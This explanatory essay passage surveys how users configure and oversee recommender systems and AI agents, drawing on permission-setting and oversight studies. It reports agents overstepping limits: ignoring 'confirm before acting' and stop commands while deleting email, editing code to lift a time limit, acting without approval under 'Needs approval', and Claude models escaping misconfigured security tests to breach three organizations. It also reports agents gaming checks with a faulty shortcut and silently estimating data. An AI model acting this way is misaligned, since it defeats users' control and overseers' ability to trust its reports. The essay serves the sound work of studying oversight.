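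Manufacturers must also explain, free of charge and in language a non-technical person can understand, how the system changes modes and how to override it. UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the authorities can guarantee that drivers will read or understand this material. In the Key Largo case, the two sides disputed whether McGee had ever read his owner's manual, which was available on the car's touchscreen.

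## Settings on recommender systems and AI agents, 2018 to 2026

Recommender systems choose the videos or posts a person sees. Their settings are harder to check than a car's driving profile, whose effect on speed shows on the speedometer. Someone who presses a button marked "show me less of this" sees the feed that follows but can't compare it with the feed they would have seen without pressing it.

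A button that does nothing can therefore seem to work. Suppose a tenth of the videos a service shows someone are about football, in random order, with 20 videos on a page. One page happens to have four football videos, twice the usual number, and the viewer presses the button in annoyance. If the button has no effect, the chance that the next page has fewer than four is

Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20−*k*), for *k* from 0 to 3,

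or about 87%. Most viewers in this position would see an improvement and credit the button. They press it when the problem is at its worst, so things usually get better anyway. A researcher could find out whether the button works by giving some viewers a working one and others a dummy, but no viewer can do this alone.

AI agents create a similar problem with higher stakes. An agent takes a goal in ordinary language and chooses its own actions, such as reading files, sending messages or buying things. Its user can limit these actions in advance, but often doesn't see what the agent would have done under a different setting.

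### Instructions, rules and sandboxes

A user can limit an agent by telling it what not to do, or by having other software stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only part of the text the agent worked from, and nothing else enforced it.

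A limit written in software can also fail if the agent can change it. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system for automating research that let users limit how long each experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster, according to *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society.

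Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, offer several stronger kinds of limit. Both combine permission rules with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent runs. The table compares the main kinds of setting.

| Setting | What it does | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Tells the model how to behave | The model misreading or ignoring it |
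| Allow, ask or deny rule | Lets an action run, asks the user or blocks it | Harm from actions that the rule doesn't cover or the user approves |
| Automatic review | Has a language model decide which actions may run | Mistakes by the reviewing model |
| Sandbox | Restricts what the agent can reach | Harm inside the sandbox, such as a bad change to a file the agent may edit |
| Bypass mode | Turns off requests for approval | Anything that no other limit blocks |

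A developer who refuses a command may mean "don't do it that way" or "don't do it at all", and the agent may respond by trying another command that would have the same result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, therefore recommend that products let users distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting a whole approach.

### When "Needs approval" does not mean approval

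In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the permission settings of five commercial agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026). The Claude chatbot had three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and the only sign that it had skipped approval was a record in the browser's developer console.

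When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. That may be the reason, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations after the fact are often incomplete or wrong. Users could stop this behavior only by blocking the action altogether.

There is a reasonable case for letting an agent write a draft without asking, since the draft goes nowhere until someone sends it and constant requests would tire people out. But the label suggests that the agent will ask first. Because the same words on the settings page can lead either to a request or to an immediate action, the page fails Dix and Runciman's test of whether a display lets its user predict what comes next. "May need approval" would be more accurate, though less reassuring.

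Michael and Roesner also found that someone who gave Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder could not revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened sessions kept it. Codex had an automatic reviewer that was off by default, which is easier to understand, but users could only turn it on for all tools at once. ChatGPT's agent mode operated a browser on a remote computer, and they could find no permission settings for that browser. The agent opened Gmail freely there, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in an ordinary chat.

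These observations describe products that change often, and outsiders can't see what triggers an approval request. The observations still show that a careful user could have formed the wrong expectation from the labels. Using the product might not correct that expectation, since a missing approval request is easy to overlook.

### Setting the rules in advance

People who tire of approving every action could instead write a few general rules beforehand. Yan tested this approach with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

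One group approved or refused every action. A second group had help from a language model, which allowed eight of the required actions and referred everything else to the user, including all seven unrequested actions. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

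| | Decided on every action | Had automatic review | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

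The people who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action themselves (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rule-setters and the group with automatic review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for them to make during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, so the rules alone accounted for few of these actions.

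It isn't clear why they approved so many. The approval rate may have been high partly because the people most opposed to an action had already chosen "never", so the assistant asked only the more willing ones. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the total includes everything that "never" blocked. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the assistant was already under control, so they looked less closely at each request. Yan's experiment can't confirm this, since the groups differed in several ways at once.

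Users who choose "ask" have to predict their own behavior as well as the agent's, because the setting's effect depends on what they decide later. Some seem to have predicted their own decisions badly. In 56 cases, a participant said before the simulated day that the assistant should never take an example action, set that action's category to "ask", and later received a request for the action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

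The clearest example is private information, where "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known that the assistant wouldn't need private information, and a real assistant might need it the next day. People might find it easier to commit to narrower rules, such as letting the assistant read messages from an airline but not from friends.

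Yan suggests that a settings page should show examples of actions that "ask" would send back to the user as requests, and estimate how often this would happen. Such a preview would help people see how much work the setting leaves them, but not how they will respond when they are busy.

People in all three groups felt about equally in control, despite the difference in what they let through. Like viewers who press a dummy button, they could not compare their day with the one they would have had under another design. The simulation took about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so people may have been less careful than usual. Yan also recruited extra participants for the group with rules after the original random assignment had ended. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 people in the group.

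### Sharing data with an assistant

An agent that may use someone's personal data also has to decide how much of it to pass on. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied these decisions with 203 adults in the US, who imagined they were training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data to complete a task. They could agree or refuse, permanently or just this once. Five of the questions included data the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that this could happen.

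Nobody made the appropriate choice for every type of data, and only 19% did so at least 90% of the time. People shared too much far more often than they shared too little. They were careful with data that sounded sensitive, and withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of cases where the task needed them. They were much less careful with data whose purpose was unclear. For example, they unnecessarily shared the name of an online workspace 89% of the time.

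People agreed to share unneeded data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task required it, but only 38% of the time when they knew it didn't. Telling users why an agent requests data could therefore prevent many mistakes, provided the reason is true. People who shared data they knew was unnecessary perhaps saw no harm in it.

Which data counts as "necessary" is also partly a matter of judgment. The researchers decided what each task required from lists of the data that each tool uses, and noted that a made-up value could sometimes replace a child's name. A parent who withheld the name may therefore have made the better choice, even though withholding it would have stopped the hypothetical tool from working.

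Wu and colleagues then built a program to make these decisions for users. It combines a language model, which learns from a person's earlier choices, with collaborative filtering, a common technique in recommender systems that uses the choices of similar people to predict what someone will choose. The program matched participants' decisions 85% of the time, and 67% when it had no earlier choices to learn from.

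At 85% accuracy, the program would get about three decisions in 20 wrong. These errors could be more serious than a bad film recommendation, because a wrong guess about a bank account may be impossible to undo. The program is also designed to predict what the user would have done, and the study found that users often share too much. Even perfect predictions would repeat users' mistakes, and users would have fewer chances to notice them because the program would not ask.

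### What users think they understand

Many people don't yet know what agents can do or how to limit them. In a study by Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 31 people talked aloud while using two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Participants generally completed the deliberately simple tasks and were impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match their expectations. The agents also produced too much text to follow, behaved as though users trusted them, and were poor at recognizing their own limits.

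Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 professional developers who used agents such as Claude Code, then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. The survey respondents may have known more, but it is also easier to claim full understanding on a form than throughout a half-hour interview. Several interviewees said they understood the agent's output but not how it chose its actions or decided when to ask permission.

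The 107 respondents who answered questions about permission requests could choose more than one description of how they handled them.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading requests carefully | 48% |
| Skimming them | 34% |
| Approving by default | 21% |
| Having become less careful over time | 34% |
| Checking more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 77% |

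These are self-reports, so carelessness is probably more common than they suggest. One developer said that reading and manually approving every request was exhausting. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. That figure does not show how many approvals were careless. If 93% of requests were harmless, an attentive user and one who clicked at random could both approve 93% and differ only in which requests they refused.

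The strongest limits developers described were on particular actions. In the survey, 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of the computer, while 98% were relatively comfortable with read-only permission. But "read-only" can be misleading when the agent also sends what it reads to a company's servers. Some interviewees considered this and decided what an agent could see before they thought about permissions.

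### Checking the work afterward

People who can't predict what an agent will do may still hope to catch its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display meant to help them do so. It listed the task's requirements, each marked as met, not met or unknown, and the agent's assumptions, such as which breed of dog to look up. Both lists linked to the relevant screenshots.

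Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Each saw four answers with the new display and four with an ordinary record of the agent's steps, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Readers can calculate how many wrong answers the employees accepted from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for each answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
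| Average time when they correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers they accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. The two extra correct judgments came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. Their confidence changed most. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less sure when it was wrong, and this doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new display, they were about equally sure whether the answer was right or wrong.

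The sample is very small, and the overall rise in confidence could be due to chance, but the design of the display is also a plausible explanation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account of its work, as an automatic version might do. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the mark appeared to confirm the result but did not directly measure it.

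An earlier part of their research shows how small an error can be. They asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the price for a child, it usually estimated one. Six of the 12 participants received answers based on such an estimate. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a larger study of 36 people overseeing agents, found that participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. Participants ran tests and inspected the output but failed to produce the evidence that would have revealed the fault. Advising them to check more would not help much unless they also knew what to check.

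An agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. One task was to calculate each fly's average speed and then average the results across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent all of them. If three flies moved at 8, 12 and 16 millimeters a second, for example, using only the second would give the correct average of 12. The same method could be badly wrong for another group of flies. In the laboratory's test, the result was close enough to pass the automatic check, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

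### Can users predict what a permission setting will do?

Passi and Singh recommend that companies explain what each setting does, and how and when to use it, so that users don't have to learn by trial and error. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't establish how well such explanations would work. None of these studies seems to have tested whether people can predict what an agent would do under a particular permission setting. Yan came closest, but measured what people chose and approved, not what they expected the rules to do.

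Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show someone a page of settings and 12 possible actions, and ask whether each action would run, prompt a request or be blocked. Someone guessing at random would get four right on average and have a 2% chance of getting eight or more. Comparing two versions of the page would show which people understood better. Repeating the test after a month of use would show whether practice helped.

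The test would work only if the right answers stayed the same, and with some agents they may not. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories, so that a user's rules can apply to them. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, its label for what the tool did varied between runs for five of them. In another test, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A user could understand the rule perfectly and still not know whether it would apply. Rules that name particular tools or files are clumsier, but users can learn when they apply.

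### When experts misjudge a configuration

Specialists can also be wrong about what a change will do. The scientists whom Passi and Singh observed disagreed about how much detail to put in an agent's instructions. One of them, who had worked closely with these agents, reasonably expected short instructions to make the agent explore more and so produce more text, which would cost more. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, but it produced more text with the detailed ones.

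Developers can also adjust a language model internally, where side effects are harder to foresee. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a direction in the space of those numbers can correspond to a feature, such as a formal tone. Adding to the numbers along that direction strengthens the feature. In a simplified case, let **a** and **b** be the directions of two features, each of length 1. Adding an amount *s* along **a** also changes the second feature by

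*s* × (**a** · **b**) = *s* × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. If "formal" and "cautious" are 70 degrees apart, adding 10 to "formal" adds about 3.4 to "cautious". A developer who checked only the tone might not notice that the model had also begun to refuse more requests. The two features would be independent if they were at right angles, but a space has room for only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. A model with more features than dimensions must therefore let some of them overlap. As with the bath taps, adjusting one thing then changes another, except that the developer may not know which other things to check.

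Mistakes in configuring a test can affect people who have nothing to do with it. Michael and Roesner cite a July 2026 case as one of the dangers of agents, in which Anthropic's Claude models escaped their tests and broke into three organizations. The breaches happened during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April. Anthropic builds these models and tests them regularly, so the cause is more likely to have been a mistaken belief that the configuration imposed a certain limit than a general ignorance of agents.

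A system might not enforce what its configuration specifies. Before an evaluation, the people running it could have the agent attempt a harmless action that the configuration should block, and confirm from outside the test that the action was blocked. They would need to repeat this check after every change, since a limit may depend on a setting that someone adjusted for another reason.
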